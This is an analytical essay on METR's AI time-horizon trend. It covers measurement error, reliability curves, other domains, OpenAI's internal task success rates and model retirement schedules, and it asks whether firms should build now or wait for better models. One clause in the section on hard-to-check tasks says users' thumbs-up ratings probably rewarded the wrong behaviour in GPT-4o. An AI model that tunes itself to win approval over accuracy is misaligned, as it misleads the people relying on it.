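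The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, which would put METR's 131 days between about 118 and 144. The horizons themselves were less reliable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of five hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half.

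An error like this leaves the doubling time almost unchanged, but it affects forecasts of when AI will reach a particular task length. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months at METR's rate since 2023. A forecast could be wrong by that much in either direction even if it used exactly the right doubling time.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had gone to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If a typical professional would take 50% longer than the people who timed the five-hour tasks, but no longer on tasks of a few minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 480 minutes instead of 320, while GPT-4's would still be 3.5 minutes. The doubling time calculated from those two models would fall from 151 days to 139, so METR would have been underestimating the pace of improvement. If less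 skilled people had timed the harder tasks, METR would have overestimated it.

### When equal ratios are unequal gains

METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems, and found instead that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, since two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

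To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted results on the fifth, and repeated this for every group. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems were outside METR's 95% intervals.

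A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task. In this range, a small change in the success rate can therefore change the estimated horizon a lot. That may help explain why the GPT-4 snapshots' horizons fell by 35% and 57% when METR revised its tasks. These snapshots are at the start of the post-2023 trend, so the doubling time depends on some of METR's least stable measurements.

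Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise, and one of their results supports it. Their second version gives each system an ability score that does not refer to time. When they converted these scores to minutes with a simple exponential formula, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the horizons from their own corrected curve. METR's trend therefore seems to capture a real rise in ability on its tasks, but the hours on its chart are less literal than they look. The ability scores rise roughly in a straight line over time, much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and become exponential only when converted to minutes.

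Difficulty may also rise with task length at a different rate beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's data. If month-long tasks are hardly any harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the doubling time could lengthen even if developers kept improving their models as quickly as before.

### The 80% horizon

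Someone who needs reliable results may care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one. METR found similar doubling times for both, but it notes that the two are not fully independent, because both come from a single curve with only two adjustable numbers (METR, 2026). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the trend than two separate measurements would be.

This can lower an agent's 80% horizon even when the agent has not got worse at anything. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, then gets better only at very long tasks. The new fitted curve has to be flatter to match the improved results, so it might reach 50% at six hours but 80% at only 50 minutes. METR suggests a more flexible curve would be better, but it had treated the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and wanted a method that was easy to understand.

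An "80% horizon" can mean the task length at which an agent passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty for that length. If some tasks of the same length are much harder than others, the first horizon is much shorter than the second. When Moss allowed for these differences in difficulty, the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten.

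### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to relate task length to reliability. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, it has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With a 50% horizon of h, its success rate on a task of length t is:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a constant failure rate per minute and a one-hour 50% horizon would pass half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Halving its failure rate would double its horizon. If its 50% horizon were five hours, its 80% horizon would be 97 minutes and its 99% horizon about 4 minutes.

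Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's original data well, but later analyses favoured a rate that changes with task length. Hamilton (2026) used a more general formula, e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

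Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of ten hours on the easy kind and 30 minutes on the hard kind. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but its overall success rate is 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 41% on three-hour tasks.

Treating these figures as one agent's progress through a single long task makes its chance of failing appear to drop from 41% in the first hour to 21% in the second and 11% in the third, provided it hasn't failed earlier. This happens because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so nearly all those left are easy. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each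 task. In METR's original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so most of the curves are probably in this range.

### What repeated runs add

METR's agents attempt each task several times, which shows how consistent their results are on the same task, something the curve doesn't measure. If every task of a given length were equally hard, an agent with a 50% success rate would often pass some attempts at a task and fail others. But Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if every attempt were independent and only task length mattered. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore reflects which tasks it gets rather than bad luck on a particular attempt.

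Zhao uses this consistency to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, passing two attempts at a one-hour task should be as likely as passing one attempt at a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. More generally, passing both attempts should be as likely as passing one attempt at a task 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task, and above 1 if it rises. This method works even when some tasks are much harder than others, as long as the attempts are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

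Merlet Echavarría (2026) separately analyzed four attempts at each task. On METR's revised tasks, the ordinary horizon was 2.39 times as long as the task length at which agents passed all four attempts half the time. With a constant failure rate, the ratio would have been four. In Zhao's formula, a ratio of 2.39 corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so agents would become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

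Even this depends on the first hour of a long task being as hard as a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, using a task in which a program could check every step. In all four, the models were less accurate on the first steps when they had to complete twice as many steps, even though the first steps were the same in both versions. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the longer version's prompt.

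METR's tasks are very different, so the effect may be smaller or larger there. METR's scores record whether an agent finished a task but not when it went wrong, so they can't show which. To find out, testers would need short and long versions of the same task, with a check at the same early point in both.

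## Whether the doubling carries over to other kinds of work

Most paid work lacks the complete instructions and automatic scoring that METR's tasks have. For example, someone who asks a colleague why travel costs rose last year may not say which costs to count, and nobody has a correct answer to check the reply against.

Reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in code and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Choosing a new research direction is one example. AI could therefore improve more slowly at such work, and its progress could be harder to measure.

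On such work, AI might handle shorter tasks but improve just as fast, or it might also improve more slowly. Suppose the horizon on one kind of work is R times as long as on another, and both double in the same time T. The second kind is then behind by a fixed delay:

delay = T · log₂ R

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach any given task length about 23 months later on the second kind of work. If horizons on the second kind double more slowly, the delay keeps growing.

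### Trends on other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks for the same trend outside METR's own tasks. It uses nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some way to estimate how long each question takes a person.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models by mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
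| Operating a computer or a website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving data | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | – |

METR's software tasks were therefore typical of intellectual work that a computer can score. Computer use was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so clumsy tools may explain part of the gap. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image.

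Driving was the clearest case of slower growth. Over five years, a doubling every 20 months gives an eightfold improvement, while a doubling every four months gives an improvement of about 33,000-fold. METR still found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

A time horizon makes little sense for some work, such as answering questions about videos. A question about one moment in a video doesn't become much harder because the video is long. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

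To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video matters to the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −2.1 to +0.3. Price, another possible measure of difficulty, also had no significant relationship to o1's success on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

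The individual doubling times are rough. Several benchmarks had no measured human times, and for one set of mathematics problems METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself. Where only an overall score was available, METR also assumed that success falls with task length at the average rate for its own tasks, on which doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If success falls twice as steeply on some benchmark, METR will count roughly two doublings of the horizon for each actual one. This shortcut did exaggerate growth on LiveCodeBench, where METR could compare it with a fuller method.

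The choice of benchmarks may bias the results too. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar ones, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. METR did not know how far benchmarks differ from real tasks, or whether they differ by a constant factor or in growth rate. In a January 2026 note, it still said that horizons differed between domains by orders of magnitude.

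### Tests of judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR extended their measurements to work that depends on judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A design can be technically flawless and still measure the wrong thing, as the 2023 prime-number test of GPT-4 did, and no program will detect that.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than being useful to METR, perhaps a minimum standard of competence.

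In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people at it. METR may have used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. METR (2026) had already used LMCA in September as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside a limited version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The quality of a philosophical argument has no answer key, so such a test has to rely on human ratings. A model that disagrees with the raters loses marks even when its score reflects something they missed.

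Neither test gives a doubling time. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but those labels only rank the models, so they can't be used to compare how fast judgment and coding improved. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks and is improving rapidly at nearly all of them. Todd also argues that how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, though they take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

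METR's results on evaluation design fit that argument but support it only weakly, because they compare just two rough grades a year apart. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, and METR's two tests depend heavily on the first two. Training on work that is hard to check is also risky, because the available score may reward the wrong thing, as users' thumbs-up ratings probably did with GPT-4o.

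### Research tasks delegated at OpenAI

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) does this for the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

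| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* explained how the company had made similar estimates for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November figures use the same rules, they cover real work but over-represent tasks with outcomes that can be checked.

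Human help made a large difference. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during an afternoon's work may still save a researcher hours, but the attempt would count as a failure in the November table.

Researchers changed which tasks they delegated, which could explain part of the rise in unassisted success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Suppose a team delegates only these two kinds of work and the agents never improve. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

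OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for monitoring between January and August, which would push the average up. They also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would push it down unless the comparison within each time band removes that effect. The Rundown AI concludes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the increase.

Spending also rose quickly. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached up to $23,000 a day. Some of the extra spending probably paid for more tasks, but if researchers also gave each task more computing, success could have risen without better models.

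The gap between 79% and 25% also shows that work can be hard for AI even when it is easy to check. Programs can test serving code for errors and measure its speed, yet agents did far worse at writing it than at watching training runs. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, which a small mistake can break. Writing it can also require knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

OpenAI's interviews provide less precise evidence about judgment. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

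Anthropic publishes a different measure, which The Rundown AI also describes. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%, so it can't have a lasting doubling time.

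### Naam's critique

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR time horizons at 80% success, then compares these with the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data comes from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people.

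| Source of the predicted horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Index scores at the frontier on September 1, 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The predicted frontier horizon was 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google gives internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If agents can do only 12-minute tasks with 80% reliability, they are far from being able to do a researcher's weekly work.

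Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work and to selection bias in benchmarks, whose designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Naam also argues the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible.

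#### Extrapolation from an index

METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon. With the tasks it had at the time, it could not reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is much harder to measure.

A simpler conversion gives a much lower result. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Fable 5, the record holder on September 1, scored 162.5. At five index points per doubling, the rate Epoch AI noted when it launched the index, Fable 5's 50% horizon would be about 20 hours. METR's original study found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so Fable 5's 80% horizon would be between 3.4 and 5 hours. That is 17 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times.

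This rule of thumb may understate recent models, but it shows how strongly the ratio depends on the conversion. It still leaves a large gap, which the error in METR's human times is unlikely to close, since ErnestScribbler found that a large systematic error would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

#### Differences between companies

The objection about Anthropic is a fair criticism of the 133-fold figure, which compares the best model from any company with agents used at OpenAI. Matching the models reduces the ratio to 33, so the difference between models accounts for a factor of about four. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

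#### Different tasks and different people

METR bases its task lengths on how long the tasks take people new to the project. In its one small comparison, these people took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers. OpenAI's time bands use "the estimated time a human would take", and that human could be a researcher who already knows the company's code.

If OpenAI's estimates refer to experienced insiders, a task estimated at two hours might take one of METR's testers 10 to 36 hours. Adjusting for that would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. If the estimates refer to newcomers, no adjustment is needed.

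The ratio may also exaggerate how much harder the internal tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, and both companies' implied horizons fall in that range. If real work follows the same pattern, a modest change in success rate could move an 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

#### Impossible tasks

A researcher may ask an agent to fix an error caused by a broken machine, or to find a deleted file. No agent could succeed, however capable. Such tasks limit the success rate and reduce the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon.

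An agent might have a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour when every task is possible. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, it has to pass 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, its 80% horizon then falls from an hour to about 12 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from five hours to 3.3. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length, so it has no 80% horizon.

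The 15% is an illustration, and the true share may be much smaller. Naam could also reply that employers care about the success rate on the work they have, including requests that turn out to be impossible. That is a good reason to report the raw figure, but it doesn't make the figure a measure of the model's ability. People would also fail some of these tasks, so a fair comparison needs their success rate.

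### A lower level or slower growth?

OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap is well supported, though its size is uncertain. It is much less clear whether the models are also improving more slowly on the real tasks.

A rough test is to draw one of METR's S-shaped curves through the March success rates and another through the October rates. Each curve passes through two points, one for the two-to-four-hour tasks at 2.8 hours and one for the four-to-eight-hour tasks at 5.7 hours, which are the geometric midpoints of those bands.

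| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth on real research tasks looks similar to growth on METR's tasks. At 80%, it looks several times slower, as Naam argues, and October's figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The two results differ because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success against task length, so the 80% point hardly moved.

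The 80% result is less reliable because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. It is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of the tasks in each month were impossible and the calculation left them out, the 80% horizon would double in about 7 months instead of 19, and the 50% horizon in about 4 months instead of 5.

The result depends just as much on the slope. Using the average slope from METR's own tasks in both months gives doubling times of 4.0 and 3.3 months for the two time bands, on either side of METR's latest figure of 3.6. None of these calculations can correct for the changing mix of tasks, and seven months is a short period for estimating a trend.

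If reliable performance on real work is lower than METR's horizon but doubles just as fast, Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at METR's latest rate, which is close to Todd's "couple of years". But if reliable performance on real work doubles only every 19 months, it grows 1.6-fold a year while METR's horizon grows tenfold. The gap would then become more than six times as large each year, and benchmark trends would be of very little use for predicting when companies could leave agents to work unchecked.

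Choosing between these forecasts would require a fixed set of real tasks, including messy ones, that successive models and experienced employees all attempt. OpenAI's monthly figures can't provide that comparison because its researchers keep changing what they ask for.

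## How firms plan around the pace

Companies have to decide before anyone knows whether those forecasts are right. A firm that wants AI to check its invoices must choose between building with today's model and waiting for a better one. If it builds now, it will rely on a model that the provider will eventually shut down.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Requests for a fixed snapshot fail once the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and tentatively plans to keep each new model for at least a year, according to its *Model deprecations*.

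| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
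| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 14 months | 60 days |

Google's schedule is similar. In May 2026, Google Cloud planned to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro available until at least October 16, which is 16 months after its release.

AI developers sometimes give only two or three months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, half of what it now promises for generally available models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but its six notices since December 2025 have each given 60 to 62 days. A firm that needs a full quarter to approve a software change would have to start before Anthropic gives notice.

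Providers retire models because old ones are expensive to keep running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) cites the cost and complexity of maintaining public access, and Anthropic also wants the capacity for new releases. OpenAI's email to developers, copied in *Deprecation notice*, gives reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models available to the public again, but this doesn't help a firm whose software stops working when a model is retired.

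A model's retirement date can also depend on where a firm buys access. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform set their own retirement dates for some Claude models, and Anthropic advises cloud customers to check which date applies instead of relying on an email. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer noted that one Google page listed October 20, 2026, while according to another, Google had announced no date.

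### What a firm has to retest

OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both the old and new models and comparing their outputs, response times and costs. For the invoice checker, this means checking format and speed as well as correct totals. The accounting software may require answers in a particular format, and a model that reasons for longer may be too slow for a waiting clerk.

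Suppose the firm runs 500 old invoices through both models. The new model gets 20 right that the old one got wrong, and 8 wrong that the old one got right. That is a net gain of 12, but someone should still check the 8. If they all come from the same large supplier, the new model could cause more trouble than the old one.

Some requests stop working altogether. Many developers used to get more consistent answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that includes this setting. Anthropic tells developers to guide the model with instructions instead, so developers have to test those instructions too. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 Pro is a special mode of GPT-6.1 Sol, which developers have to request through a particular interface.

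Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the versions customers have fine-tuned from it. After January 6, 2027, existing customers will no longer be able to create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-serve platform. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own invoices will lose that model on January 14, and may have to get the same results from a general model with better instructions.

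Firms may also need to move their tests. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its tools for testing models, to shut down on November 30, 2026, eleven days before GPT-5's scheduled shutdown. A firm that keeps its test invoices and correct answers in its own files can rerun the tests on any provider's models.

The time a firm spends on retesting depends on how often it switches models. If each switch takes ten working days, a firm that switches only when it has to, every 14 months or so, spends about nine days a year on retesting. A firm that adopted each of OpenAI's main releases, one every 56 days, would spend about 65 days a year. It would get each improvement sooner, but many of those improvements are small.

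### The Claude 4 shutdown

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on June 15. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either model would fail after that date. Customers had to find and replace the models themselves.

A Make customer might have set up a workflow a year earlier and forgotten which model it used. Make could suggest a replacement, but only the customer could tell whether the new model still sorted their emails or read their invoices correctly.

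Make suggested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Sonnet 4.6 is February 17, 2027, so a customer who switched at the June deadline could count on only eight months before having to switch again. Customers who moved from Claude Haiku 3 to the recommended Haiku 4.5 in April 2026 could count on even less time, because the earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 was in October. Haiku 4.5 was still available in early December, but Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time.

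A firm should therefore check how long a replacement model is likely to stay available, as well as how good it is. Switching soon after a model's release gives the firm the most time before it has to move again, but also makes it one of the first to run into the model's faults, such as the image bug that OpenAI fixed three days after releasing two GPT-6 models.

A three-year contract for one named model would probably outlast the model, so the firm needs the right to switch to its successors. Fixing the price for the whole term is also risky, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. A second provider offers some protection against a sudden shutdown, but only if the firm tests both models regularly, which roughly doubles the testing.

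### Build now or wait?

Computer users have long had to decide whether to wait for better technology. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when an astronomer should start a long calculation at once and when they should wait and buy a faster computer. They say they wrote the paper in two days, but the mathematics is sound.

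Suppose a project would take W months if it started today, and the time it needs halves every T months. If the firm waits s months before starting, the total time until it finishes is:

F(s) = s + W · 2^(−s/T)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. Waiting pays as long as one more month of it takes more than a month off the project. The best time to start is when the two effects are equal, which is where the derivative of F(s) is zero:

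1 = W · (ln 2 / T) · 2^(−s/T)

Solving for s gives the best wait:

s = T · log₂(W · ln 2 / T)

For a 24-month project and a halving time of six months, W · ln 2 / T is 2.77, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.47. The best wait is therefore 6 × 1.47, or about 8.8 months. The project then takes 8.7 months, so the firm finishes after 17.5 months instead of 24.

| Wait before starting | Time the project then takes | Total |
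|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 8.5 months | 17.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 1.5 months | 25.5 months |

Waiting anywhere from six to twelve months gives nearly the same result. If the formula gives a negative number, which happens when W is less than T / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the halving time, the firm should start at once. With a halving time of six months, this limit is 8.7 months. For computers that doubled in speed every 18 months, Gottbrath and colleagues put it at 26 months. Even above the limit, waiting can save little time. In their example, waiting a year before starting a 41-month calculation saves just over three months.

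The result also depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If the invoice firm waits 8.8 months but the halving time is 12 months instead of 6, it finishes after 23.2 months and saves less than one month. If the halving time is 18 months, it finishes after 25.9 months and would have finished sooner by starting at once.

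### Why waiting usually loses

The formula requires the time it takes for a project's duration to halve, which none of the popular doubling figures measures. When METR's time horizon doubles, agents can complete some longer tasks, but a two-year project doesn't become a one-year project. Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Somebody has to spend time finding and fixing the flaws that the program doesn't detect.

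Some of the work won't get faster. Half of the 24 months might go on getting access to suppliers' records, agreeing on what counts as an error and persuading the auditors. If only the other 12 months of work get faster, the best wait before starting falls from 8.8 months to 2.8, and the firm finishes after 23.5 months, about two weeks sooner than if it had started immediately.

There is also a difference between buying a computer and using an AI model. Gottbrath and colleagues assume that the astronomer has to finish the calculation on the machine they started with. A firm using AI can begin with today's model and switch to a better one halfway through. If it always uses the best model available and all its earlier work remains useful, it finishes after:

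F = T · log₂(1 + W · ln 2 / T)

For the 24-month project, this gives 11.5 months, six months sooner than waiting. On these assumptions waiting never helps, because anything the firm completes in the first nine months leaves less to do later. The figure is optimistic, since every switch requires retesting and a better model may make some of the early work pointless. But even if the firm threw away all the work from those nine months, it would finish no later than if it had waited, though it would still have paid for that work.

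Waiting can also cost revenue. Suppose the finished product will earn $100,000 a month. A firm that waits and finishes after 17.5 months will have earned $650,000 by the end of month 24. A firm that starts at once will take the full 24 months to finish, but it can sell a limited version from month 6. If that version brings in at least $37,000 a month, this firm will have earned more than the one that waited.

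A firm also learns from its early users what it needs to build. The invoice firm might discover that the arithmetic is easy and that most of its losses come from suppliers billing twice under different names. It can turn those cases into tests for later models. A firm that waits will start with a better model, but it will still have to learn what it needs to build.

Waiting makes more sense when today's models can't do the job and a partial version is useless. Even then, the firm doesn't need a model with a one-year horizon to do a one-year project because, as Cotra points out, longer work is usually easier to divide. Several people can build different parts of a shop's website at the same time, but they can't split up the work of debugging one failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will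 fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

### How far ahead forecasts have held up

A firm that decides to wait for better models is relying on a forecast. Cotra published predictions with specific dates in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and Ryan Greenblatt published others in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

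| Quantity | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2025 | Cotra, December 2024 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |
| Doubling time of METR's horizon | Greenblatt, August 2025 | 170 days | About 110 days in METR's update of November 2026 |
| Best ECI score, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 169 | 174 by November 9 |
| Longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 12 hours by February, at least 16 by May |

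All four forecasts underestimated the pace of AI, or probably did. But Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Only the revenue prediction was far too low, and that may be partly because the starting figure was wrong. The survey put 2024 revenue at about $4.5 billion, but a friend of Cotra's thought $6.4 billion was closer.

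#### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's ECI forecast was close to a straight-line extrapolation. The best score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which gives 169.5 by the following January. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 with several weeks of the year left, so the rise was about a third larger than Cotra had expected.

The horizon forecast is harder to score. In March, Cotra raised the year-end guess from 24 hours to more than 100. By November, the best models could finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, which fits a horizon of 40 hours better than one of 24. But finishing some of these tasks doesn't establish a 50% success rate on them, and Kinniment and colleagues had also changed the tasks by then.

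In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions about specific achievements. Cotra had given five of them about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. AI models helped with the scoring.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
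| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
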